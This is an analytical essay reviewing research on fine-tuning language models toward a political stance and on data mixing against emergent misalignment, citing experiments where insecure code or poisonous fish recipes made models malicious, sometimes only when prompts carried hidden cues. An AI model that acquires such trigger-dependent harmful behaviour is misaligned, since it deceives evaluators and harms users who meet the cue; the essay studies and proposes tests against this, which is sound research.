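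The assistant tone of the general answers might also have lowered the mixed models' scores, since all of their published results come from the GPT-4.1 judge. But tone probably doesn't explain the whole reduction. Rewriting every economics answer in an assistant's tone, with no general data, left about 63% of the rightward spillover and 84% of the leftward spillover, while mixing in general data left 12% and 51%.

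### Half Trump, half Victorian prose

In an informal experiment published online, a researcher added a different kind of non-political data. The researcher took 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the Victorian naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace and used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite them in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-4o-mini then labelled nearly all the rewritten passages politically neutral, and rated more of the rest left-wing than right-wing.

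After fine-tuning on the rewritten passages, GPT-4.1 gave significantly more authoritarian answers on the Political Compass test. The researcher ran the test ten times for each model. A second model, trained on an even mixture of rewritten and original excerpts, also became more authoritarian, but to a lesser degree. These results suggest that training a model on a writing style can also give it a political persona, and that making half the training set plain prose doesn't fully suppress that persona.

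When a model trains on economics and coding, it can use the subject of the prompt to choose which kind of answer to give. In this mixture, both halves were about evolution and only the style differed, so the subject gave no such clue. The model may learn to use each voice about half the time, which would make the Trump persona less frequent without limiting it to particular prompts. The experiment also had no target issue, so it can't measure whether mixing was selective.

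If the mixed set was the same size as the rewritten one, it contained only 424 Trump-style passages, and having fewer of them could by itself explain the smaller shift. Training a model on 424 rewritten passages and nothing else would show how much the original Victorian prose contributed.

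## Mixing as a remedy for emergent misalignment

Experiments on emergent misalignment report how much of the trained behaviour survives mixing, which Graham and colleagues' 1:1 test did not, but they study harmfulness rather than political opinion. Betley and colleagues described the effect in 2025, after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In the comparison with political fine-tuning, insecure code corresponds to the target issue, and malice on other subjects corresponds to the spillover.

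### Adding 5% harmless answers

In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) looked for safeguards that a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models. Such a safeguard must not interfere with ordinary learning, so the team counted it as a success if a model still learned the harmful behaviour within its own domain, which makes the experiment a fair test of selective mixing.

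The researchers fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with low-rank adapters on four harmful datasets, one of Python code with hidden vulnerabilities and three of subtly dangerous advice on law, medicine and security. Each run made one pass through 5,400 examples. The mixed runs added about 270 examples (5%) from the harmless part of WildGuardMix, a public dataset of mostly synthetic answers on a wide range of subjects.

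The team measured spillover with eight open-ended questions, each asked in three formats, and measured the trained behaviour with 30 held-out questions from the same domain as the harmful data. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100, separately for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers. The "selected" examples were picked with a scoring method from the same dataset as the random ones.

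| Harmful data | Questions | Harmful data only | Random examples added | Selected examples added | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | General | 4.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Code | Code | 51.6 | 51.7 | 52.8 | 25.7 |
| Legal | General | 25.3 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Legal | Legal | 22.7 | 21.2 | 21.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical | General | 19.8 | 4.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Medical | Medical | 51.7 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 35.8 |
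| Security | General | 26.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Security | Security | 16.8 | 17.2 | 18.2 | 6.6 |

Mixing random examples into the legal training data cut general misalignment from 25.3% to 2.3%, but lowered the rate on legal questions only from 22.7% to 21.2%. After subtracting the original model's near-zero rates, spillover retention is 9% and target retention is 93%. With selected examples, they are 3% and 96%. No political experiment has reported comparable figures for both measures.

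The KL penalty limited general misalignment about as well as random examples did, but it cut the legal rate to 8.7%, a target retention of 38%. This is probably because Kaczér and colleagues computed the penalty on the harmful answers rather than on a replay pool, so it limited the change that training on those answers produces. The penalty also prevented learning from harmless data. On an arithmetic task in which plus and times swap meanings, accuracy was 30% after ordinary fine-tuning, 29% with random examples and 0% with the KL penalty. Applying such a penalty to the gun answers would probably weaken the gun stance too.

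Many of the models' answers were incoherent, and incoherent answers never count as misaligned. After security training, adding random examples raised the share of incoherent general answers from 19% to 26%. This increase could explain some of the drop in misalignment, but not much of it, because the misaligned share of coherent answers also fell, from 33% to 2% for security and from 33% to 3% for legal advice.

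Kaczér and colleagues ran each setting once. They list two results for the same KL setting on legal data, which differ by 0.8 points on general questions and 0.5 on legal ones, so gaps of about a point mean little. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also cites evidence that misalignment rates change substantially when researchers rescore the same answers with another judge or threshold. Kaczér and colleagues rescored a subset with GPT-4o and found that the absolute scores could shift but the ranking of methods stayed the same.

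They also trained models on harmless versions of the four datasets, a control that most political studies lack. After training on secure code alone, 1.3% of general answers were misaligned, about a third of the rate after insecure code. After training on harmless legal, medical or security advice, the rate was 0.3% or less, so nearly all the spillover from those three datasets came from their harmful content.

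Mixing removed less of the spillover in a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. With 5% random examples, general misalignment fell from 40.8% to 3.2% after legal training but only from 35.4% to 11.3% after medical training. Mixing also weakened the trained behaviour more in some domains. For example, the rate of misaligned answers to security questions fell from 25.3% to 21.3%, whereas it did not fall in the 7B model.

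### How the selection works

The selection method looks for answers that an aligned model finds natural and a misaligned one finds surprising. For each candidate, a question with its answer, the team computed the average loss per answer token, using the same formula as in training. They did this with the original model, giving $\ell_{\text{al}}$, and with deliberately misaligned models, whose average loss is $\bar{\ell}_{\text{mis}}$. The score is

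$$s = \frac{\bar{\ell}_{\text{mis}} - \ell_{\text{al}}}{\ell_{\text{al}} + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$. An answer with a loss of 1.0 under the original model and 1.4 under the misaligned ones scores $0.4/1.1$, or 0.36. The constant matters for short answers, whose loss may be very low by chance. If the two losses are 0.02 and 0.06, the score is 0.33, but without $\varepsilon$ it would be 2.0 and the answer would go to the top of the ranking.

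The team chose examples using misaligned models that had not been trained on the dataset under test. For the insecure-code run, they used models trained on legal, medical and security advice. This matters for a company that doesn't know what its next customer will upload.

Many of the top-ranked answers were refusals, since misaligned models often comply where an aligned model would decline. Training on them made the model's answers more incoherent, so the team removed any answer with a word such as "sorry" or "cannot" near the start. The "selected" column in the table includes this filter, which seems to account for much of the benefit of selection. Without it, selected examples left 2.4% general misalignment after legal training and 2.9% after security training, no better than random examples (2.3% and 1.4%). The published comparison doesn't include random examples with the same filter,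 which would show how much the score itself adds. In the 32B model, even filtered selection did slightly worse than random choice on legal and security data.

Kaczér and colleagues also replaced the answers in the random examples with the original model's own answers to the same questions. This change more than halved forgetting in Shi and colleagues' factual-learning experiments, but it did not reduce spillover in Kaczér and colleagues' 7B model, where general misalignment was 2.5% after legal training and 1.6% after security training. It did make the answers more coherent. After security training, 17% of general answers were incoherent, compared with 26% when the added answers came from the public dataset.

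### A mixture that failed

Minder and colleagues also mixed ordinary chat data into harmful advice, in an appendix to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They trained models on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement of extreme sports, with and without added conversations from the public UltraChat dataset. Mixing slightly lowered the misalignment rate for some topics but did not eliminate the problem. The choice of harmful dataset made far more difference than mixing did, with financial advice causing the most misalignment and medical advice the least.

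The scoring doesn't explain why Minder and colleagues' result is so different from that of Kaczér and colleagues. Both teams used the same thresholds for alignment and coherence, and Minder and colleagues calculated their rate among coherent answers only. Minder and colleagues don't state their mixing ratio, but it would be surprising if they had chosen a very small share of chat data when 5% had worked elsewhere.

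The added data may be the reason. UltraChat contains everyday conversation. WildGuardMix comes from a project on detecting safety risks, jailbreaks and refusals, and refusals ranked high when Kaczér and colleagues scored the dataset. Even its harmless part may therefore show an assistant handling requests that resemble the test questions. The harmful datasets also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the added data. Training on one harmful dataset with each kind of added data in turn would show whether the added data is the reason.

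*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the subject of the added data matters. In that study, a model carried behaviour from its training domain into questions about privacy, where that behaviour was inappropriate. Adding general safety data, even in larger amounts, left misalignment on the privacy test high, but as few as 50 good answers from the test's own domain reduced it substantially. This was an easy case, because the 50 examples came from the same set as the test questions. In practice, as the study points out, a developer would first have to find the contexts that need protection.

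The political equivalent would be to add a few dozen baseline answers on each issue the developer wants to protect, instead of thousands of coding answers. Whether 50 would be enough for a political issue is unknown.

### Why the harm spreads

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trace the spread of misalignment to characters a model learns about in pretraining. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in nine domains, including car maintenance, law and mathematics. All nine sets caused broad misalignment, but correct answers to the same questions did not.

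The OpenAI team then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into millions of separate features. They searched for features that became more active after harmful fine-tuning and tested whether changing them changed the model's behaviour. The most influential one, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers.

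Their explanation is that a villain gives bad advice about cars, so making the model more like a villain lowers the loss on bad car advice. A villain also behaves badly in other situations, so the model starts to do the same. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four open-weight models, where harmful fine-tuning also suppressed features related to the model's identity as an assistant.

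Forgetting how to refuse harmful requests explains less of the misalignment. Wang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse such requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

A model could in principle learn to give bad advice only about cars, but Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* that training favours general misalignment. As Kaczér and colleagues summarise the argument, general misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights and is more stable. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) suggests that this is because the directions that encode a misaligned persona exist before fine-tuning, so training only has to strengthen them. Changing the learning schedule doesn't seem to help. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*,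 Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several schedules and found no strong run that stayed better aligned on other subjects while fitting the harmful data equally well.

The toy model of political opinions has the same feature, since splitting a move of 1 between the shared part and the target's own part takes a smaller change than moving only the target's own part ($\tfrac{1}{2}$ instead of 1, as a sum of squares). InhibitFT freezes neurons to make the shared part harder to change. Added examples instead penalize changing it, because a model that has changed everywhere fits them badly.

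Soligo and colleagues also found that a KL penalty suppressed the spread of misalignment, but a little further training without the penalty brought it back. If political spillover returns in the same way, a developer who used mixed data to confine a stance to guns would have to keep mixing in that data when later fine-tuning the model on more gun answers.

### Correct answers in the same domain

Wang and colleagues also tested mixtures, but they combined correct and incorrect answers from the same domain. They kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of incorrect answers. In health, misalignment appeared when a quarter of the answers were incorrect, while in code it appeared only when three quarters were.

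Adding correct health answers looks much less efficient than adding 5% general examples in the Qwen experiments, as Kaczér and colleagues point out. The comparison is loose, because the two teams used different models, test questions and judges. A plausible reason for the gap is that correct health answers contradict the incorrect ones on the same kind of question, much as answers in favour of gun control would contradict a stance against it. Training on both teaches the model to be harmful less often. General examples don't contradict the incorrect health answers, and they penalise harm on other subjects, which is what a developer needs to confine the behaviour to health.

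In the health and code mixtures, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data was incorrect, but the misalignment score was still zero. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained on some mixtures show no harm on standard questions but behave harmfully when the prompt resembles the harmful data.

Good data can also reduce misalignment when it is added after the harmful fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-4o model on insecure code, then trained it further on either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 steps of four examples each, misalignment had fallen to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice. By the end of this training, the model given secure code wrote less insecure code than the one given health advice. Health advice thus seems to have removed the spillover while leaving more of the narrow behaviour in place.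 A developer could apply the same order to politics by training first on guns and then on baseline answers about other issues.

In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples also seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, but differences in response length largely explained the effect. With response lengths equalised, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Added political answers should therefore match the stance answers in length, or the model may learn to tell the two apart by length alone.

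### Whether the analogy holds for politics

Mixing in general examples can counter emergent misalignment because the broad change depends on a mechanism shared across topics, and the added examples demonstrate behavior without that change. Political opinions probably also depend on a shared mechanism, given the political neurons that topics share and the effect of the country-music answers on GPT-4.1. The evidence is weaker than for misalignment, though, because nobody has found a single "conservative persona" feature in a model and shown that it controls the spillover.

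The second condition is much more doubtful. General data, such as a helpful answer about fixing a leaking tap, is evidence against malice because a malicious assistant might give harmful advice. But a libertarian and a socialist would give the same answer, so it isn't evidence about the assistant's views on taxes or guns.

But general data did reduce political spillover in the 1:1 test, leaving 12% of it in one model and about half in the other. In the 7B Qwen model, adding only 5% random examples left between 5% and 22% of the increase in general misalignment, depending on the domain. The difference may arise because general examples contain less about politics than about harm, but the models and measures differ too much for a firm comparison.

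If general data limits political spillover by restoring a harmless assistant, it should remove extreme answers before ordinary partisan ones. The right-leaning economics model instead kept a larger share of its added extremity than of its ordinary spillover. This is only weak evidence against the analogy with emergent misalignment, because it comes from one model and the prompts strongly push for extreme content.

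The rate of misaligned answers also cannot fall below zero. The original Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers to 0.08% of the general questions, and using added data to reduce that to zero would be uncontroversial. But left-leaning data added to offset the drift from a right-leaning gun stance may overshoot and leave the model further left than it was originally.

The misalignment scores may also make mixing look better than it would on a political scale. An answer counts as misaligned only if its alignment score is below 30. Suppose the original model's answers all score 90, harmful training lowers them to 20, and mixing raises them to 40. Mixing then cuts the misalignment rate from 100% to zero, but it cuts the average shift only from 70 points to 50, a retention of 71%. Political studies usually average their scores without a threshold, so a mixture with the same underlying effect would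 look far weaker. Average alignment scores for the Qwen models would show how much the threshold matters.

One of the 44 prompts in the test by Wang and colleagues is about the model's political beliefs. But the grader checked answers for malice and illegality, so an ordinary partisan answer would have counted as aligned. None of these experiments measured whether harmful training or mixing moved a model to the left or right.

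### Choosing examples by political lean

A method based on the selection score might find added examples that do carry political information. Nobody seems to have tried this, so what follows is based only on reasoning.

To apply this method directly to politics, a developer who wants a model to oppose gun control would first train a few throwaway copies on right-leaning answers about other issues, such as economics and immigration, to use in place of the misaligned models. The developer would then score each candidate answer by how much less likely it is under the right-leaning copies than under the original model, and keep the answers with high scores. Coding answers should score close to zero and be excluded.

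This version has a flaw that doesn't arise with harm. The answers that right-leaning copies are least likely to give will tend to be the most left-leaning ones in the pool, so the selected set would act as opposite-stance data. Filling the pool with the model's own baseline answers wouldn't prevent this. Those answers leave the model's stance unchanged on average only if they are a fair sample of what it would write, and keeping the most left-leaning ones biases the sample.

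A safer method would select questions and leave the answers to chance. For each question $q$, the original model writes $n$ answers $a_1, \dots, a_n$. The developer measures their loss under one copy trained on right-leaning answers ($\ell_R$) and another trained on left-leaning ones ($\ell_L$), then calculates

$$s_q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|\ell_R(q,a_j) - \ell_L(q,a_j)\right|$$

A high score means that the direction of political training strongly affects how the model would answer. The developer adds the highest-scoring questions to the training set, each with all of its sampled answers or a random selection of them, regardless of which way the answers lean.

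Comparing two partisan copies also deals with the problem that Kaczér and colleagues had with refusals. If both copies have learned to state opinions, both will assign a low probability to "I don't take political positions", and the difference between them will be small. The same goes for academic prose or any other feature that the two sets of training answers share. However, a question that the original model nearly always declines would score low, even if the model's answers lean strongly when it gives them. The developer would have to protect such questions in another way.

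The method requires each model's probabilities for answers it didn't write, so an open model such as Gemma-3 12B would suit a first trial. Before any mixing, it would be useful to score ordinary coding and how-to questions in the same way. If they score near zero but still reduce political spillover when mixed in, their effect must come from something other than political content, such as the assistant persona.

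The trial could compare three mixtures of equal size: general answers, baseline answers to random political questions, and baseline answers to the highest-scoring political questions. The test issues should be absent from both the mixtures and the partisan copies' training data. Otherwise, the model might do well only because it had memorised its old answers on those issues.

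## Spillover that returns when a prompt resembles the training data

A model fine-tuned to oppose gun control without spillover gives the trained answer to questions about guns and its old answers to other questions. But the training data may fit another rule equally well, which is to give partisan answers whenever a prompt resembles the stance examples. A model that learned this rule could answer plain questions about immigration as it did before training, but give more right-wing answers when the questions share the training set's wording or format. Tests that use only plain questions can miss this conditional spillover.

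The two conditions can easily coincide, as they did in the 1:1 test by Graham and colleagues. Its economics examples were academic, while its general examples dealt with practical tasks and were longer (roughly 330 tokens each versus 230, judging by the study's token counts). The mixture therefore covered only two of the four combinations.

| | Formal, academic wording | Everyday wording |
|---|---|---|
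| Economics | Partisan answers | No examples |
| Other subjects | No examples | Ordinary answers |

A rule based on subject and a rule based on wording both fit the training data, and they differ only on combinations of subject and wording that the data leaves out. If the model follows the wording, it will give partisan answers to formal questions about prisons and lose its economic stance when someone asks about taxes casually. The second failure would matter to a tenants' union with a rent-control chatbot, since few tenants write formally.

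### Poisonous fish recipes

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues studied this problem with harmful training data. For one experiment, they generated fish and seafood recipes that each contained something dangerous, such as baked cod with crushed oleander leaves, and safe recipes for dishes without fish. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. All the recipes had the same form, so fish was the only obvious sign of whether a request called for a poisonous recipe or a safe one.

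The team then asked eight general questions, each in a plain version and a version about fish or the sea, and sampled 100 answers to each. For GPT-4o trained with 20% poisonous recipes, they highlight three questions whose plain versions produced no misaligned answers. In the fish and sea versions, 8.7% of answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% when they wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 1.4% when they were planning a seafood dinner party with historical figures. The model also matched the original on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, so a developer who relied on standard checks would have passed it.

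In GPT-4.1, misalignment was less confined to prompts that resembled the training data. The main text reports no misaligned answers to plain questions at any mixing ratio, but the appendix shows that GPT-4.1 gave some even with 10% poisonous recipes.

A fishing trip has little to do with cooking, so the models applied the condition more widely than the training data required. A model that learns to be partisan only about guns might likewise answer a question about library funding differently because the user mentioned a gun shop.

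### Insecure code among chat answers

In a second experiment, the harmful and harmless examples differed in both subject and format. The team mixed insecure code with chat answers to requests from a public Anthropic dataset. They tested each model on the eight general questions, first without a system prompt and then with a system prompt to fill in a template and return the answer as a Python string. The table gives the share of misaligned answers, averaged over three training runs.

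| Test prompt | Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Any share up to 90% | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
| Code-style | 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Code-style | 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Cutting insecure code from 90% to 20% of the training data lowered the misalignment rate on code-style prompts by only 11% in GPT-4o and 28% in GPT-4.1. Some misalignment remained even at 5%.

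Other reminders of code also raised misalignment, including a web-application template around the question and, to a lesser extent, a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. The team found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1, including when they replaced the insecure code with bad security advice. For the bad advice, the cue was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner, which an ordinary user might well make.

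GPT-4.1 had written the chat answers, so they were baseline answers for that model. It still had a higher rate than GPT-4o on code-style prompts. The two models may differ in other ways, but mixing in baseline answers to unrelated questions doesn't rule out conditional behaviour.

The averages also hide large differences between questions. When a code-style prompt offered to grant GPT-4o a single wish, the model's misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code, then fell as the share rose further. The team trained six models instead of three at shares of 20%, 50% and 90%, and the confidence intervals for the peak and the trough did not overlap, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. On some other questions, misalignment appeared suddenly above a threshold. In a political model, a mixture that limits conditional spillover on average could still work poorly on one issue,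 such as policing.

Dubiński and colleagues say that mixing often eliminates misalignment on plain prompts and also lowers the rate when cues are present. They report that in the original research on emergent misalignment, GPT-4o's misalignment rate was 20% on plain prompts and 65% on prompts that evoked code. After training on a mixture with 90% insecure code, the rate on code-style prompts was 25%. This comparison is rough because it spans separate experiments, but the rate fell proportionally much more on plain prompts, from 20% to below 0.4%.

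They suggest that fine-tuning lowers the loss in two ways, by changing the model's general tendencies and by teaching it tendencies tied to particular contexts. Mixing in other data reduces the general change but may not remove the contextual one. The models that Kaczér and colleagues trained with 5% added harmless examples may therefore still have some conditional misalignment, despite their low misalignment rates.

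### Harmless training afterwards

The team also fine-tuned models in sequence, first on insecure code alone and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 harmless chat examples. After 10,000 examples, 0.41% of GPT-4o's answers to the eight code-style questions were misaligned, mostly on two of the questions. Its published rates on plain questions were between 0% and 0.1%. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the code-style questions. The pattern was similar in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and when the team took the harmless examples from a different dataset.

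I find this result more encouraging than the paper's framing suggests. A rate of 0.41% is about one answer in 250. With 6,000 coding answers followed by 10,000 chat answers, insecure code makes up about 38% of the training data. Going by the averages in the table, mixing the data in that proportion would have produced misaligned answers to between 22% and 25% of the code-style questions.

However, the tests after the chat training covered only general questions and didn't check whether the models still wrote insecure code. The later training may have removed that narrow behaviour along with the broad one. A model trained to shift its stance on guns could lose that shift in the same way, so a political version of this experiment would need to measure the gun stance again after the second round of training.

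### Conditional behaviour without mixing

Conditional behaviour can also arise without mixing. Earlier experiments had hidden misalignment behind a trigger by combining 3% harmful examples with 97% harmless ones. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, removed the harmless examples and trained three open models only on harmful data that contained contextual triggers. Baseline misalignment rates of 9.5% to 23.5% fell to between 0.0% and 1.0% when test prompts lacked the trigger, and returned to between 12.2% and 22.8% when they included it. Rephrased triggers also worked, so the models were responding to meaning as well as exact wording. A political model trained only on stance answers could also have some conditional spillover, and researchers should measure it there before attributing the effect to mixing.

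A change in opinions may stay confined to the format of the training data. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes models trained to match people's survey answers, using only the letters of the options. Training on almost any topic brought the models' multiple-choice answers on other topics closer to people's, but in a qualitative comparison, their free-form answers looked no different from the original model's. However, these models weren't learning a partisan stance, and their training data contained no free-form answers to teach them to write differently. Changes learned from free-form text may not be confined in the same way, since training on economics essays did change GPT-4.1's choices between lettered options.

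Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found that incidental features of a prompt can change how finished assistants behave, including Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Developers train such models on many separately made datasets, each with its own formatting and phrasing. A model can learn to associate that formatting and phrasing with the behaviour in the dataset, and may then reject a true fact because of the format of the question. A developer who adds a public instruction set to a file of partisan essays also combines separately made datasets, so the model may learn similar associations.

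### What might happen in a political mixture

No experiment seems to have shown that mixing makes political spillover conditional. The hypothesis is based mainly on the experiments with harmful data, though the 1:1 economics test gives it slight support. Both mixed models kept a larger share of their spillover on the environment than on any other topic. The right-leaning model kept 40%, compared with its average of 12%, and the left-leaning model kept 82%, compared with its average of 51%. Questions about the environment often involve costs and regulation, so they may resemble the economics data more than questions about personal relationships do.

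Part of the movement on environmental regulation may instead be consistency, since a model's economic views have some bearing on that topic. The pattern also doesn't hold for criminal justice, where the left-leaning model kept 70% of its spillover and the right-leaning model kept none. A simple first check would be to compare environmental questions that mention costs with ones that don't.

Conditional spillover matters more when the cues that trigger it are common in users' conversations. Few users of a general assistant mention fishing, but nearly every conversation with the tenants' union's chatbot would involve rent control, and a tenant might then ask about policing or schools. For a chatbot built around its target issue, a question without cues at the start of a new conversation is unusual, so low spillover on such questions would be weak evidence of what most users see.

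### Cue-matched tests

A cue-matched test uses two prompts about the same issue, only one of which resembles the training data. In the first version to try, the prompts would differ only in wording. The plain prompt might be "Should public schools teach religion?" and the formal one "What determines the appropriate role of religious instruction in public education?" The formal prompt shouldn't mention efficiency or costs, because those words would invite economic reasoning as well as match the training set's style.

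*Framing the Narrative* (2026) sets out a similar design for politically loaded terms. It keeps the substance of a question constant, slants the wording towards one political side or the other, and compares the answers with a control. It also tests questions with a built-in political assumption, but warns that a model may respond to the assumption itself. A formal rewrite that adds a new premise would have the same problem.

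The second test would ask about another issue straight after a question on the target issue. For example, the user might ask about taxes, get an answer and then ask about prison sentences. The first answer could skew the result, because a fine-tuned model that gives a right-leaning answer about taxes might lean right on prisons just to stay consistent with the conversation.

Earlier answers can also affect models that haven't been fine-tuned. Graham and colleagues placed five economics examples in a conversation with the original GPT-4.1 as earlier exchanges. Its answers to new economics questions moved by −0.15 after right-leaning examples and +0.17 after left-leaning ones. To separate the effect of the subject from that of a partisan answer, a researcher could give every model the same neutral answer about taxes, then repeat the test with the same partisan answer. If the fine-tuned model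 moves after the neutral answer and the original doesn't, the subject alone is acting as a cue.

A third test, modelled on the fish experiment, would use prompts that mention the target issue in passing. For example, the user could say they have just read an article about gun licences, then ask about library funding. Having the user say they own a gun shop would be less useful, because the model might adjust its answer to please a gun owner.

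The original model has to answer every version of the prompt too, because cues can change the opinions it expresses even without fine-tuning. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's o3-mini was neutral on the Kashmir dispute when asked directly, but took a side under all four alternative prompting methods. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that reminding models they were completing a political test moved the results of most runs slightly towards the centre.

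Let $s_i(m, c)$ be model $m$'s average score on issue $i$, with $c = 1$ when the cue is present and $c = 0$ when it isn't. If $m_0$ is the original model, the conditional part of the spillover is

$$C_i(m) = \big[s_i(m,1) - s_i(m_0,1)\big] - \big[s_i(m,0) - s_i(m_0,0)\big]$$

Here is an invented example for one issue, scored from 0 (right) to 1 (left).

| Model | Plain question | Formal question |
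|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Trained on right-leaning answers only | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Trained on the mixture | 0.58 | 0.38 |

On plain questions, the mixed model shifts by −0.02 and the stance-only model by −0.20, so the mixed model retains 10% of the spillover. On formal questions, the shifts are −0.17 and −0.25, so it retains 68%. The conditional part of the spillover, which is the formal shift minus the plain shift, is −0.15 for the mixed model but only −0.05 for the stance-only model, so mixing made the spillover more conditional. Comparing the mixed model's formal answers with the original model's plain ones would give a shift of −0.22, which overstates the spillover because the original model already scores 0.05 lower on formal questions.

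The same tests should cover the target issue. If the model expresses the economics stance strongly on formal questions but weakly on casual ones, it has partly learned to tie the stance to formal wording. Held-out questions in the style of the training set would not reveal this, and would overstate how well the model retains the stance with ordinary users.

No political mixing study appears to have run these tests. Graham and colleagues report results for their mixed models on only two sets of questions, the ten ordinary topics and the prompts for extreme right-wing content. They used the earlier-exchange format only with models that had not been fine-tuned. Chen and colleagues may have unintentionally run something closer to these tests. They generated their questions on all six topics in the same way, so their test questions probably resembled the training questions. That resemblance could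 be one reason why some spillover remained despite the 52,000 ordinary examples, but showing this would require the same model's answers to plainer questions.

### Adding examples that separate the two conditions

A developer could try to prevent conditional spillover by adding the combinations of topic and wording that the mixture lacks. For an economics stance, this means adding baseline answers to formal questions about other issues, and partisan answers to casual questions about economics. Wording would then no longer predict whether an answer should be partisan. The developer could also add conversations in which the model answers a tax question with the trained stance, then answers one about prisons as it did before training. Nobody seems to have tried this with political data.

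The added examples may limit spillover only on prompts that contain the same cues as those examples. In *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, Riché and nielsrolf (2026) looked at seven experiments with inoculation prompting. This method adds an instruction to the training prompts that explains an unwanted behaviour, so that the model is less likely to show the behaviour without the instruction. Riché and nielsrolf argue that researchers can misread how a behaviour generalises if they don't control for differences between training and test prompts.

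Dubiński and colleagues found that the cues that trigger misalignment can be hard to guess. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant. At test time, harmless system prompts also triggered misalignment, including an instruction to be truth-seeking. Misalignment was especially high with an instruction not to worry about offending politically correct people.

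A developer who fills the empty cells should therefore keep at least one kind of cue out of the training data. For example, if the mixture includes formal questions and two-part conversations, passing mentions of taxes could be saved for the final test.

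## The mixing ratio and its cost to the trained stance

A developer also has to decide how much data to add to the stance answers, because too little may leave the spillover in place and too much may weaken the trained stance. Published ratios are hard to compare because researchers count the added data in different ways and hold different variables constant.

### Examples, tokens and loss weight

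Suppose a training file has $n_s$ stance answers with an average length of $\ell_s$ tokens, and $n_a$ added answers with an average length of $\ell_a$. The mixing ratio by examples and the mixing ratio by tokens are

$$r_{\text{ex}} = \frac{n_a}{n_s+n_a}, \qquad r_{\text{tok}} = \frac{n_a\,\ell_a}{n_s\,\ell_s+n_a\,\ell_a}$$

The mixing ratio by loss weight is the number $r$ in

$$L = (1-r)\,L_{\text{stance}} + r\,L_{\text{added}}$$

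A replay loss with weight $\lambda$ on the added data has the same form, with $r = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$.

Only the loss weight affects the model directly. If the training program averages the loss within each answer first, short and long answers count equally, and $r$ equals the ratio by examples. If the program averages over all tokens in a large batch, long answers count for more, and $r$ is close to the ratio by tokens.

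Graham and colleagues mixed 200 economics answers with 200 general ones, so general answers made up 50% of the examples. They were longer than the economics answers and made up roughly 59% of the tokens. This is an estimate from the study's token counts, which are totals for groups of models and may include the questions. GPT-4.1 trained on one example at a time, so the general answers probably carried 50% of the loss weight, though OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service computes the loss.

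A gap of nine percentage points between the ratio by examples and the ratio by tokens matters little, but the gap can be much wider. In Terry's sports experiment, each training answer was only a team name. If an equal number of 330-token coding answers were added, they would make up 50% of the examples and about 99% of the tokens. A program that averages the loss over tokens would then give the team names about 1% of the loss.

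Studies also calculate the mixing ratio differently. Kaczér and colleagues calculated their 5% relative to the number of harmful examples, so the added data made up 4.8% of the combined file. Chen and colleagues describe a mixture as 1:50, meaning one political answer for about fifty general ones, which is a mixing ratio of 98%.

### Adding data or replacing it

If a developer keeps every stance answer and adds general data, training takes longer. Kotha and Liang point out that a replay share of $\rho$ requires $1/(1-\rho)$ times as many steps, so a 50% share doubles the training and a 98% share multiplies it by fifty. The extra computing is manageable for a few hundred answers.

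Alternatively, a developer can keep the training set the same size and replace some stance answers with other data, half of them at a 50% mix. A fall in spillover might then come only from having less stance data, so the experiment also needs a model trained on the remaining stance answers alone.

Limiting the number of updates has a similar effect. GPT-4.1 received 800 updates when trained only on the economics answers and 1,600 when trained on the 1:1 mixture. If Graham and colleagues had stopped the mixed run at 800, the model would have trained on each economics answer about twice instead of four times.

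### Full dilution and full separation

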